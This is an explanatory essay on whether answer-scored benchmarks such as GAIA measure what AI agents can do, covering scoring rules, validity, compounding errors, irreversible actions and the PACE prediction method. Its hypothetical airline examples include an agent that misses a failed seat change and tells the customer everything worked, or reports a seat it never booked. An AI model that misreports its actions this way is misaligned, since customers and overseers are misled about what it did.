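# Can question-answering benchmarks with short, checkable answers measure what AI agents can do?

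## What answer-scored benchmarks test and what agents do

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In an answer-scored benchmark, each task is a question with one short correct answer, such as a number, a name or the letter of an option, and the score depends only on whether the model's answer matches the reference answer. Researchers first used this format to test what language models know and how well they reason. They now also use it to test agents, which are language models run in a loop in which the model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Besides answering questions, agents send emails, edit files and cancel orders, often over dozens of steps, and they have to fix their own mistakes along the way.

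Benchmarks with short, checkable answers are common. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 40.7% used it for the whole score. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Most of today's agent benchmarks are too recent to be in the review, so these figures describe the practices that the field brought to agent testing.

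Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, write that benchmark results shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, adds safety certification and claims of regulatory compliance. *More than Marketing* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners in academia, industry and policy, who were comfortable using benchmarks to compare one model with another. However, those working on products and policy often found the scores insufficient for deciding what to use in practice. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, calls the gap between what standard benchmarks measure and what companies need from agents the "agentic disconnect". Roig works for Kamiwaza, a vendor with its own benchmark to promote, but the complaint is common.

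The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and it allows benchmarks as one way to identify such models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that does not represent the Commission's position, suggests merging scores from a basket of benchmarks into one number and comparing it with a reference model's. The basket can include agentic tasks in software engineering and machine learning, but the worked example uses only the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond, the competition problems of MATH-level-5, and the short programming exercises of HumanEval. A model can take all four without using tools or acting on anything. Yet the Act also requires the Commission to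 consider a model's level of autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether to designate it as subject to the extra duties.

### Changing a flight booking

Suppose a customer asks an airline to move a Tuesday flight to Thursday, provided the change costs no more than $100. A language model on its own can only write a reply. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding software, called a harness, that gives the model tools, keeps track of what has happened and calls the model again after every step. Many researchers, including Kirgis and colleagues, call this software a scaffold and use "evaluation harness" for the separate system that runs and grades a test.

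The environment is the airline's booking system, including its database, payment service and outgoing mail. The state is the condition of that system at a given moment, such as who holds which seat and what each customer has paid. The agent first fetches the booking, the fare rules and the list of Thursday flights. These are read actions, which return information without changing the state. The agent then charges the customer's card $80, assigns a new seat and emails a confirmation. These are write actions, which change the state, and somebody may have to undo them if they are wrong. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on the coverage and difficulty of agent benchmarks, makes much the same distinction between tool calls that modify the state of the world and those that return an observation.

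The trajectory is the full record of the run, with every action, observation and message in order. If the last Thursday seat sells just after the agent has charged the card, the payment goes through but the seat change fails. A competent agent notices the failure, refunds the $80 and offers another flight, which is called error recovery. A worse agent misses the error message and tells the customer that everything worked. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, contains a very similar example, in which an agent may end its run by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic also points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. If the harness doesn't pass error messages to the model, the model can't learn that the seat change failed, and it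 will look careless however capable it is.

### Tests without tools, tests with tools, tests of actions

A test designer could build at least three quite different tests out of this one job, and arguments about benchmarks often run them together.

| Kind of test | The flight task in that form | What the model does | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-free question benchmark | The prompt contains the ticket and the fare rules. What is the fee for a change to Thursday? | Reads the prompt and answers | The fee it gives |
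| Tool-assisted question benchmark | Which is the cheapest Thursday flight that this ticket allows? | Searches, opens pages, calculates, then answers | The flight number it gives |
| Interactive benchmark | Move this customer to Thursday for at most $100. | Looks things up and changes the booking | The bookings and charges at the end, or the agent's actions |

MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) are familiar tool-free question benchmarks, and few people would mistake either for a test of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gives a formal definition of an agentic benchmark, which requires that later actions depend on earlier observations and that critical information stay hidden until the agent retrieves it. The paper classes MMLU and GSM8K as tests of static reasoning because they lack these properties.

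*AgentVQA* (2026) is harder to classify. It has 1,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from 23 datasets, with 200 each on web navigation, robotics, first-person video, games and spatial planning. A model receives observations from an agent's situation and picks an action, a position or a predicted state from a list of options. The benchmark's definition of an agentic task includes the perception and reasoning that goal-directed interaction requires, so a question can qualify even though no interaction takes place. This is a reasonable way to test those component skills, since a model that cannot tell which button to press is unlikely to complete a task that depends on pressing the right one. But the model never receives an error message after choosing an option, and a wrong choice does not leave it in a worse position for the next question.

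On a tool-assisted question benchmark, the agent does act, sometimes at length. It may run searches, open documents and execute code before it answers. Examples include GAIA and BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the open web but easy to check.

Interactive benchmarks score what happened in the environment. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) defines this formally. Each task has a prompt, an initial environment, a target, a scoring rubric and a program that verifies the result. The run starts in a state $s_0$, which combines the states of all the tools involved, and ends in a state $s_H$. The target defines a set $S_G$ of acceptable final states, and the agent succeeds when $s_H \in S_G$. To succeed, it must make the lasting changes the task calls for and leave everything else that matters intact. An agent that moves the right customer to Thursday but also cancels someone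 else's ticket fails, however good its closing message is. The customer-service benchmark tau-bench also uses this method, called final-state scoring. Trajectory scoring also grades the steps the agent took.

The frequent complaint that answer scoring tests no interaction is true of question benchmarks without tools, and about half true of those that allow tools. When tools are allowed, searching, reading and recovering from a bad search all affect the score, because an agent that does them badly will usually give a wrong answer. But these benchmarks don't test whether an agent can change its environment and deal with the consequences, and they give no credit or penalty for how the agent reached its answer. Showing that MMLU involves no actions therefore proves nothing about GAIA. GAIA's long browsing sessions also don't show that it tests whether an agent can change a booking.

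### GAIA as the model case

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT, contains 466 questions for testing "general AI assistants". The researchers published 166 of the questions with annotations and withheld the answers to the other 300 for a public leaderboard. All the questions are in English, and some come with a file such as a spreadsheet or a photograph.

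The paper gives one sample from each of three levels:

- **Level 1.** How many people actually enrolled in a clinical trial on *H. pylori* in acne patients that ran from January to May 2018, according to the NIH website? The answer is 90.
- **Level 2.** A photograph shows a pint of ice cream. By what percentage does its butterfat content lie above or below the US federal standard, as Wikipedia reported that standard in 2020? The answer is +4.6.
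- **Level 3.** NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006 shows two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller. Of the members of the smaller astronaut's NASA group who had flown by August 2023, which one had spent the least time in space, and how many minutes was it? The answer is "White; 5876".

Every answer is a number, a few words or a short list, and a program marks it by a method called quasi exact match. A standard prompt requires the model to end with its final answer in a set form, without units, articles or abbreviations unless the question calls for them. The program then removes minor formatting differences, according to the type of answer, before comparing it with the reference answer. This is necessary for the astronaut question, which calls for a comma as thousands separator although the reference answer has none.

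The levels depend roughly on how many steps and tools the human question-writers needed. The 146 questions at Level 1 generally call for at most one tool and no more than five steps. The 245 at Level 2 take about five to ten steps and a combination of tools. The 75 at Level 3 have no upper limit on either. These boundaries are loose. The acne question is at Level 1, although the annotator who wrote it recorded eight steps. The annotator searched for "nih", opened the site, searched it for "h pylori acne", switched to the clinical trials, clicked on the right one, checked its dates, opened the tabular view and scrolled down to the enrolment figure. This took eight minutes in a web browser. All eight steps only read information and left the trial registry unchanged.

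Mialon and colleagues chose short answers to avoid the problems of grading open-ended work. Human grading becomes less practical as the output gets longer or more specialised. Using a language model as the grader introduces biases, such as a preference for whichever option comes first, and fails when the model under test is better than the grader. A single factual answer avoids both problems and takes almost no effort to check. They also distrusted multiple choice, because a model can reason wrongly and still pick the correct letter.

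The paper's more interesting argument is an analogy with proof of work, a computational puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to verify. Annotators were told to write questions whose answers did not appear in plain text anywhere on the internet. An agent that answers "White; 5876" has presumably found the photograph, identified the astronaut and gone through the group's flight records, because it is hard to see how else it would have arrived at those minutes. On this view, a correct answer is evidence that the agent completed the steps. The paper acknowledges that a model may skip a step because it has memorised a piece of evidence that the question-writer had to look up.

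Questions of this sort take a lot of work to write. To check the 623 drafts, two more people independently answered each question. Of the drafts, 68% passed, and the authors repaired or discarded the rest. They estimate that each question took about two hours of annotators' time. They acknowledge that the details needed to leave only one right answer can make a question sound unnatural. Real users ask vaguer questions, and a useful assistant would cite its sources or choose the most trustworthy one.

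Two of the limits that the GAIA paper acknowledges bear directly on agents. First, GAIA does not grade the path to the answer, because several paths may be valid and the authors saw no simple way to grade them. The reasoning trace is therefore an optional field on the leaderboard. Second, GAIA requires nothing beyond "clicks" on websites, so agents do not have to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting. The authors did not want test runs to spam real websites. *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), Hugging Face's announcement of the successor Gaia2, called the original "read-only".

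Answer-scored benchmarks do test some error recovery. In one run that the paper reproduces, GPT-4 with a browsing tool had to name the colours of the object under which James Bond hides at the end of *Goldfinger*. Its first search used the word "object". After reading a page about the ending, it searched again for "parachute" and got the answer, orange and white. But to recover from the poor first search, it only had to search again. It didn't have to undo anything, such as a mistaken charge.

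Benchmarks with short answers can also test write actions. Mialon and colleagues sketch a future test in which a system makes a complicated series of changes to an image and then answers a question it can get right only if it made the changes properly. The same method would work for an airline test, which could have the agent rebook a group of passengers and then ask it for a seat number that exists only if the rebooking went well. GAIA's restriction to reading was a decision about content, made for good reasons in 2023, and was not required by the answer format.

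In GAIA's first results, GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% and human annotators scored 92%. The top score on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* is now 93.36%, from an entry dated June 2026 that combines four models in one system, so the benchmark is close to solved. But a score depends on the agent design as well as the model. On *GAIA Benchmark*, a Princeton leaderboard that uses 165 of the public questions, Claude Opus 4 scores 57.58% with one agent design and 30.30% with another. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact gap means little, but a 27-point difference seems too large to be chance.

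### Covering a capability and predicting it

Benchmark researchers have borrowed vocabulary from psychologists, who have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The thing a test is meant to measure is called the construct. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the idea of construct validity its modern form.

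Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues identify the construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task as school word problems and the metric as exact match. If a model has merely memorised the problems, its score is high but the claim about its reasoning is false. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity.

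Content validity is a narrower concept, the degree to which the tasks cover the whole construct. Caban gives the example of a benchmark that is presented as a measure of agents' tool use but samples only what is easy to score automatically, such as whether API calls succeed. Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with, or predict, an outside measure of the same thing. An airline could check it by giving several agents a question benchmark, letting each handle a few hundred booking changes under supervision, and seeing whether the agents with better scores mishandled fewer bookings.

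Much of the disagreement over answer-scored benchmarks comes from an ambiguity in the claim that they "represent" agent capability. The claim can mean that the tasks cover the relevant domain or that the scores support claims about future behaviour. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls the first content validity and the second predictive validity. GAIA does not cover the whole of agent capability, as a reader can confirm by going through the questions, none of which requires a booking. Whether its scores predict future behaviour is an open question until someone collects data. Doctors use blood pressure to estimate the risk of a stroke, even though a reading contains no part of one. Similarly, an agent that is good at identifying astronauts may also be good at changing flights, because both depend on following instructions and keeping track of a plan over many steps.

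A benchmark can also cover a job fairly well but predict little. A benchmark of ten realistic booking changes may have this problem, because with so few tasks the score depends too much on luck.

Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A set of exam questions could in principle meet that standard without including any write actions. A company choosing between two models can often rely on prediction too, since it mainly needs to know which will do better. Prediction is less useful to someone who has to certify that an agent will not cancel the wrong customer's ticket. A failure that occurs once in a thousand bookings may have little connection with average scores on any benchmark, and it cannot be observed in a test where the agent is unable to cancel tickets.

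## What a correct final answer does and does not imply

The theoretical objection to answer scoring is that it checks only the final answer, while what an agent can do includes which actions it takes, what those actions change and how it deals with its own mistakes. Good and bad conduct can lead to the same answer, so two agents can get equal scores even if an airline could safely use only one of them.

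These premises are true and the conclusion follows, but it establishes only that agents with equal scores can behave differently. How often they do depends on how many bad ways there are to reach the correct answer, and on how likely an agent is to use one. A question with four options has many, but GAIA's astronaut question, whose answer is "White; 5876", may have almost none.

### Three ways to score one run

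Write a run of $H$ steps as

$$\tau = (s_0, a_1, o_1, s_1, \ldots, a_H, o_H, s_H, y)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the agent observes afterwards, $s_t$ is the resulting state of the environment and $y$ is the final answer. With $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the scoring rules are:

$$\text{Answer match:}\quad A(\tau) = \mathbf{1}[\,y = y^*\,]$$

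$$\text{Final-state match:}\quad F(\tau) = \mathbf{1}[\,s_H \in S_G\,]$$

$$\text{Trajectory check:}\quad T(\tau) = \mathbf{1}[\,c_j(\tau) = 1 \text{ for every check } c_j\,]$$

Here $y^*$ is the reference answer, $S_G$ is the set of acceptable final states, and each $c_j$ is a test that may use any part of the run. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, define several such tests for customer-service agents. One requires every action to comply with company policy, and another requires the agent's claims about its actions to be accurate. Some tests need a person or a language model as judge, but others are ordinary programs. *GroundEval* (2026), for instance, uses no model judge to test whether an agent had permission to see the evidence it used.

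Suppose seat 14C is the only one left on the Thursday flight. The customer wants to move to that flight and know the seat number. The airline's database stores the total each customer has paid, but not the individual payments.

| What the agent does | Answer match | Final-state match | Trajectory check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the fare rules, moves the customer, charges $80, reports 14C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
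| Moves the customer, charges $80 twice, refunds one payment, reports 14C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Moves the customer, cancels a stranger's ticket by mistake, reports 14C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds that 14C is free, reports it and never books it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the change correctly, reports 14D | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Answer matching checks only $y$. Final-state matching ignores the order of events, anything the agent undid before the end, and $y$ itself, so it passes the agent that sends the customer to the wrong seat. It is not simply a stricter version of answer matching. How much it misses depends on what the state records. If the database kept every payment, the final state would show the double charge. If it kept a complete log of the run, a final-state rule could test anything that a trajectory rule can. In practice, Cao and colleagues found policy violations in many runs that a customer-service benchmark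 had marked as passes.

A designer might try to get around this by giving points for every state along the way. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that such rewards, which depend only on the current state, cannot express every ranking of trajectories that a person might want. For example, suppose an airline requires the agent to get consent before charging a card. The same charge is right in one run and wrong in another, but it must earn the same points in both unless the state records the consent.

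A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because an agent can investigate well and still get the final answer wrong. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports an experiment on AgentClinic, a test in which an agent gathers evidence about a patient and then names a diagnosis. The experimenters kept the gathered evidence fixed and had the model produce the diagnosis again, ten times for each of 200 runs per model. Most diagnoses stayed the same, but with weaker models the last step was close to a coin flip on a substantial minority of runs. The experiment used only cases on which the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so the effect is probably smaller across the whole test. This source of noise does not arise on benchmarks such as tau2-bench, where the score depends on the environment's state.

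### Which tasks need interaction at all

The scoring rule is one matter and the task is another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* calls a task agentic when

$$1 - \frac{V_{\text{single}}}{V_{\text{inter}}} > \delta$$

$V_{\text{inter}}$ is the expected success of the best interactive policy, which chooses each action based on everything observed so far. $V_{\text{single}}$ is the expected success of the best function that turns the prompt into a response in a single pass. The left-hand side is the share of achievable success lost when the agent cannot interact. The threshold $\delta$ varies with the task.

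Take $\delta = 0.2$ and some invented success rates. On "What is the capital of Peru?", the best interactive policy might succeed 99% of the time and the best single pass 98%. The gap is 1%, so the task is not agentic. On GAIA's question about enrolment in the acne trial, the rates might be 95% and 5%, a gap of about 95%. On the booking change, they might be 90% and 0%, a gap of 100%, because a single response with no tools can't change a booking. Both tasks are well above the threshold. The definition depends only on how much interaction helps, so a task made up entirely of reading can be agentic. One of the paper's six agentic benchmarks is BrowseComp-Plus, which requires locating information across many websites.

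The problem with $V_{\text{single}}$ is that, for a fixed question like the acne one, the best single-pass function just outputs the answer, "90", which reduces the gap to zero. The paper therefore defines "agentic" relative to what current models can do. It notes that SWE-bench, whose tasks are bugs in real software projects, may stop being agentic once models can fix the bugs in one attempt. A model that read the trial registry during training is already close to the function that outputs "90". The booking change is less affected by this problem, because a model can't learn from training which seat is free this afternoon.

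### Small errors over many steps

Small error rates add up over the long tasks that agents do. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the standard calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If every step succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and the agent never corrects a mistake, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. At 98% per step, the agent completes fifty steps with probability $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$.

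Success falls to a level $s$ when the task is $\ln s / \ln p$ steps long. At 98% per step, the agent has a 50% chance of success on a task of about 34 steps, and at 99% on one of about 69. This is a problem for tests made of short questions, because a rise from 98% to 99% looks like a small final gain on them even though, by this formula, it doubles the length of task the agent can manage. The problem is less serious for GAIA, whose harder questions already take many steps.

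Real agents correct some of their mistakes. If an agent repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors, each step leaves an unrepaired error with probability $(1-p)(1-r)$. With $p = 0.98$ and half the errors repaired, this probability is 1%, and all fifty steps succeed with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$.

A repair rate of one half is a fair guess. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and 32.8% on web tasks, typically within three. At those rates, agents in the fifty-step example would succeed about 64% and 51% of the time. But the formula treats a repaired error as if it had never happened, which seems too generous. Among runs that contained errors, agents finished the task in 60.0% of those where they repaired every error, 20.6% of those where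 they repaired none, and 18.0% of those where they repaired only some. Repairing only some errors did not help, as one would expect if a single remaining error is enough to make a task fail.

An answer-scored test can capture all of this, provided that its questions take fifty steps and each step affects the result.

### Errors that stay made

A failed search costs time. A wrong write action may cost something that no later step can recover. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions by what it takes to reverse them:

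- Reading a file or querying a database leaves nothing to undo.
- Creating a file has an exact inverse, which is to delete it.
- Booking a ticket has no exact inverse, but the agent can compensate by cancelling it for a fee. Likewise, it can send a correction after a mistaken email.
- For a settled payment, or for unique data deleted without a backup, there is no acceptable remedy.

Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent takes an action that conflicts with what the user wants, and that it can't undo but only compensate for, no later planning avoids the loss. This follows directly from their definitions. They were thinking of users who change their minds halfway through a task, but the result also applies to an agent that has made a mistake.

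Suppose forty of the fifty steps in the airline run are reads and ten are writes. The agent notices every failed read and repeats it until it works, so failed reads only make the run longer. Each write has a 2% chance of causing a lasting error. The probability that a run has no lasting errors is then $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$, however often the agent retries afterwards. Out of 1,000 customers, about 183 would have at least one lasting error. The same agent would score nearly 100% on a question benchmark built from the forty reads alone.

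Allowing an agent three attempts at a question raises its chance of getting at least one correct answer, but retrying a task that involves writes can make things worse. If each write has a 98% chance of doing no lasting damage, and the agent carries out ten new writes in each of three attempts at a booking, the chance that none of them does lasting damage falls to $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%.

Reads can also cause lasting harm. An agent that opens another customer's medical request cannot undo the breach of privacy, and a misread fare that it never notices can turn into a wrong charge. Many writes are easy to reverse, although this depends on more than the type of action. In experiments with files, databases and web browsers, Waghmare and Sufi (2026, *Can You Undo It?*) found that recovery depended on whether anyone had saved the earlier state, what had changed since, and which route back the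 agent took. They also drew up reversibility ratings for 536 tools, which disagreed with the tools' own labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The 2% in the example therefore has to mean the chance of a lasting error, and a company would have to measure it for its own systems.

### When the steps are not independent

The figures so far assume that every step independently has the same 2% chance of error, but real runs differ in difficulty. Suppose that half the runs are easy, with no errors, and half are hard, with a 4% error rate per step. The average is still 2%, but fifty steps without repair now succeed about 56% of the time instead of 36%, because all the easy runs succeed and only 13% of the hard ones do. The success rate for the ten writes barely changes, from 82% to 83%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, similarly treats independent errors as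 a useful starting assumption that nobody has confirmed as a law, and describes outcomes that tend to be either fine or disastrous.

Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple task, looking up a number for each word they received and keeping a running total, and planted mistakes in the record of the model's earlier turns. The more mistakes they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason at length before they answer were largely unaffected. In the fifty-step example, this effect would not change the 36%, because the first error already ends the run. It would lower the 61%, which holds only if the agent performs as well after a repair as before.

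Researchers have not settled whether agents fail more or less often as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the failure rate is constant. Each agent would then have a half-life, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate probably falls. Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length cannot settle the question. If some tasks are hard throughout and others are easy throughout, agents fail the hard ones early, so the average failure rate falls even though the rate is constant within every task.

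Repeated runs give more information. If the failure rate stays constant over time, two successes in a row on ten-minute tasks are as likely as one success on a twenty-minute task. Zhao made this kind of comparison using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks agents can complete. In one release of the data, the results for five leading models suggested that the rate was not falling. That conclusion depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and in another release the result depended on how METR had obtained its figures for how long humans take. The 36% and the 61% are therefore illustrations and should not be used as forecasts for any particular agent.

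### The proof-of-work defence

GAIA's comparison of its tasks to proof of work is the best reply to the theoretical objection. If a correct answer is proof that the agent carried out the steps needed to reach it, nobody has to read the trajectory.

The idea comes from *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992), which proposes making the sender of each email compute a function. The function must take moderate effort to compute, its result must be easy to check, and computing it for many messages must take about as much work per message as computing it for one, so that bulk mailers gain no advantage. One of the paper's examples is the square root of a number modulo a large prime, which takes many multiplications to find and one to verify.

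GAIA's answers resemble proofs of work in that they are easy to check and most take some effort to find. The analogy is weakest when earlier work can be reused. Dwork and Naor prevent reuse by feeding the message, its destination and the time into the function. GAIA asks the same questions on every run, so a model can recall an answer or an intermediate fact from its training data instead of finding it. Experiments that take away the tools show that models do answer some questions from memory. *Indistinguishable Proofs of Work or Knowledge*, by Baldimtsi, Kiayias and colleagues, presents a protocol designed so that the verifier cannot tell whether someone did the work or already knew a secret. A final answer on its own leaves the same ambiguity, though unintentionally. New questions, or old ones with fresh numbers, would largely remove it.

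Lucky guesses matter less than critics suggest, at least for answers like GAIA's. Let $w$ be the share of questions on which an agent completes the steps, $c$ its chance of a correct answer when it does, and $g$ its chance when it does not. Then

$$P(\text{steps completed} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{wc}{wc + (1-w)g}$$

If $c = 0.95$, a strong agent that completes the steps on 60% of questions will have completed them for 99% of its correct answers when $g$ is 1%, and for 85% when $g$ is 25%, as with four options. For a weak agent that completes the steps on only 10% of questions, the figures are 91% and 30%. So a weak agent that picks the right option out of four was probably lucky, but it probably did complete the steps if it gave the right number of minutes in space. Memory also raises $g$, and can raise it much further than guessing does.

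*TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to grade the trajectories of research agents, argues that answer scoring on tests such as GAIA and BrowseComp makes it impossible to tell an intelligent solution from a lucky or inefficient one. This is correct about inefficiency, since an agent that opens two hundred pages to find the answer gets the same score as one that opens five. The claim about luck is too strong, because an answer such as "5876" is hard to guess.

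There must also be no shortcut around the steps, and a benchmark designer cannot guarantee that. The steps that GAIA's annotators wrote down are one route among several. Mialon and colleagues found that models without tools scored points on some questions that the annotators had marked as needing images or unusual file types, because those questions had another solution. Finding a shorter route is a sign of skill and should not be penalized. But a correct answer then shows only that the agent found some route, and it may not have used the abilities that the question was supposed to test.

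*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a task that comes close to satisfying all these premises. The agent must compute an MD5 hash, a 128-bit fingerprint of a text, through a chain of 196 tool calls that depend on one another. If the text is new, the agent cannot have memorized the hash and has almost no chance of guessing it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and doesn't correct its errors, would finish only about 2% of such chains. To finish half, it would need to get each step right about 99.65% of the time. Regular success is therefore strong evidence that the agent is accurate over many steps, even though the answer is a short string that a program can check instantly. It would not be such evidence if the agent could run code, since standard software computes the same hash with a single command.

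### What the answer depends on

A correct final answer is evidence only about the steps it depends on, which are those where a different result would have changed the answer. These can include searching, reading, calculating, keeping a long chain of results in order and recovering from a bad search. They can also include write actions, when the designer asks about something that exists only if the agent made the right changes. A correct answer could in principle show that the agent did all of these successfully, provided that memory, guessing and shortcuts have been ruled out.

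A correct final answer cannot show that an agent avoided mistakes that leave the answer unchanged. The agent that cancelled a stranger's ticket still reported 14C correctly. A designer could also ask for a fingerprint of the whole database after the run, which a stray cancellation would alter. That would amount to final-state scoring, and it would still miss the payment that the agent took twice and refunded, as well as a charge made without consent. Someone or something has to examine the trajectory to check whether the agent asked permission, kept to the required order and told the customer the truth along the way.

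A read-only test also cannot measure how often an agent makes lasting errors, even if its questions are long and well protected. Its scores may still predict how often those errors happen, but we would need data to know whether they do.

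## Correlations between question scores and agent scores

To find out whether question scores predict agent scores, researchers give the same models both kinds of test and compare the results. They usually report Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same models. For $n$ models without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 when both tests rank the models identically, about 0 when the rankings are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If two tests rank five models and disagree only about which comes third and which fourth, the correlation is 0.9.

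Attempts to predict agent performance in this way date back at least to the 2024 work of Ruan and colleagues on "observational scaling laws". As Zhu recounts in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), they reduced a table of benchmark scores to a few underlying dimensions and used these to predict other results, including results on agent tasks. Findings from later studies range from correlations below zero to a rank correlation of 0.9.

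### How PACE predicts agent scores

The most thorough attempt is *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), which uses 100 cheap test items to predict a model's score on an expensive agent benchmark. It draws these items from more than 44,000 candidates in 19 benchmarks that need no agent loop. The benchmarks cover knowledge, instruction following, planning problems, short programming exercises and visual puzzles, among other things.

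The four targets are GAIA and three coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real bug report and the project's code, and the agent succeeds if its edited code passes a set of tests. SWE-bench Multimodal does the same with bug reports that contain screenshots or diagrams. SWT-bench asks the agent to write a test that fails before the bug is fixed and passes afterwards. The target scores come from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that runs every model in the same harness.

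Song and colleagues used 14 models and repeated the following procedure for each target:

1. They set one model aside and worked with the other 13.
2. For every candidate item $i$, they calculated its relevance $|\rho_i|$, the size of the rank correlation between the 13 models' scores on that item and their scores on the target.
3. They picked one group of items by relevance alone. They picked another by relevance multiplied by leverage, which measures how much an item contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of scores. The two groups together contain 100 items.
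4. For each group, they fitted a regression that turns a model's results on the items into a predicted target score. To keep the regression from depending too much on which tasks the target happened to contain, they fitted it to many random resamples of those tasks.
5. They blended the two predictions into $\hat{y} = \lambda \hat{y}_L + (1-\lambda)\hat{y}_G$, where $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and compared the result with the real score of the model they had set aside.

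After 14 rounds, every model has had a turn as the unseen one. This is called leave-one-out testing.

| Target | Mean error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models put in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 78.5% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85.4% |
| SWT-bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90.1% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84.4% |

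Random guessing would put half of the pairs in the right order. PACE also costs far less than 1% of the price of a full agent evaluation. By the paper's estimates, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified costs about $1.19 per task, or roughly $600 for all 500 tasks, while most of the candidate items cost less than two cents each.

Testing on unseen models is essential because a good fit can be misleading when there are thousands of times more items than models. Even if none of the items had anything to do with agents, hundreds of them could reach a correlation of 0.7 with 13 models' scores by chance. The paper compares PACE with Lasso, a standard regression method that selects items and fits their weights in one step. Lasso's average error was 0.51 points on models it had already seen and 5.69 on unseen models. PACE's error rose much less, from 2.88 to 3.80.

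### Whether PACE beats guessing the average

An error of 3.8 points is impressive if agent scores range from 20% to 90%, but not if they all lie between 70% and 77%. The natural baseline is to ignore the questions and always guess the average agent score of the other models.

Song and colleagues don't report this comparison directly, but one of their Lasso runs probably amounts to it. Lasso penalises a regression for using items, and the heaviest penalty they tried probably eliminated all of them, so the regression could only predict each model's score as the average of the others. That run had an average error of 7.49 points and a rank correlation of 0.00. The correlation doesn't fit this reading, because leaving out a stronger model lowers the average of the rest. The predictions should therefore rank the models in exactly the reverse order of their true scores, for a correlation of −1.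 The software may have recorded 0 when no items were left. If this reading is right, PACE's error is roughly half that of predicting the average.

The advantage is smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where the models' scores were close together. Seven of PACE's models appear in the programmer Simon Willison's February 2026 chart of the benchmark's top ten, with scores between 71.4% and 76.8%. Guessing each model's score as the average of the other six gives a mean error of 2.1 points, about the same as PACE's 2.09. This comparison favors guessing because a top-ten list leaves out weaker models, and the scores also come from a different harness. In PACE's own data, the best Lasso setting was off by 2.82 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the heaviest penalty must have done at least as badly. PACE therefore probably beats guessing on this benchmark, though possibly by less than a point.

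The correlation of 0.67 on SWE-bench Verified is also very uncertain. With 14 models, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 0.9. Without the resampling in step 4, the correlation was only 0.39. Some of the difficulty comes from the benchmark scores themselves. When it launched its index in January 2026, OpenHands (2026) noted that the leading model was only slightly ahead of several others on this benchmark. For an agent that solves three quarters of 500 tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks is about 1.9 points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models took the same tasks, but their order still depends too much on chance for any set of questions to predict it reliably.

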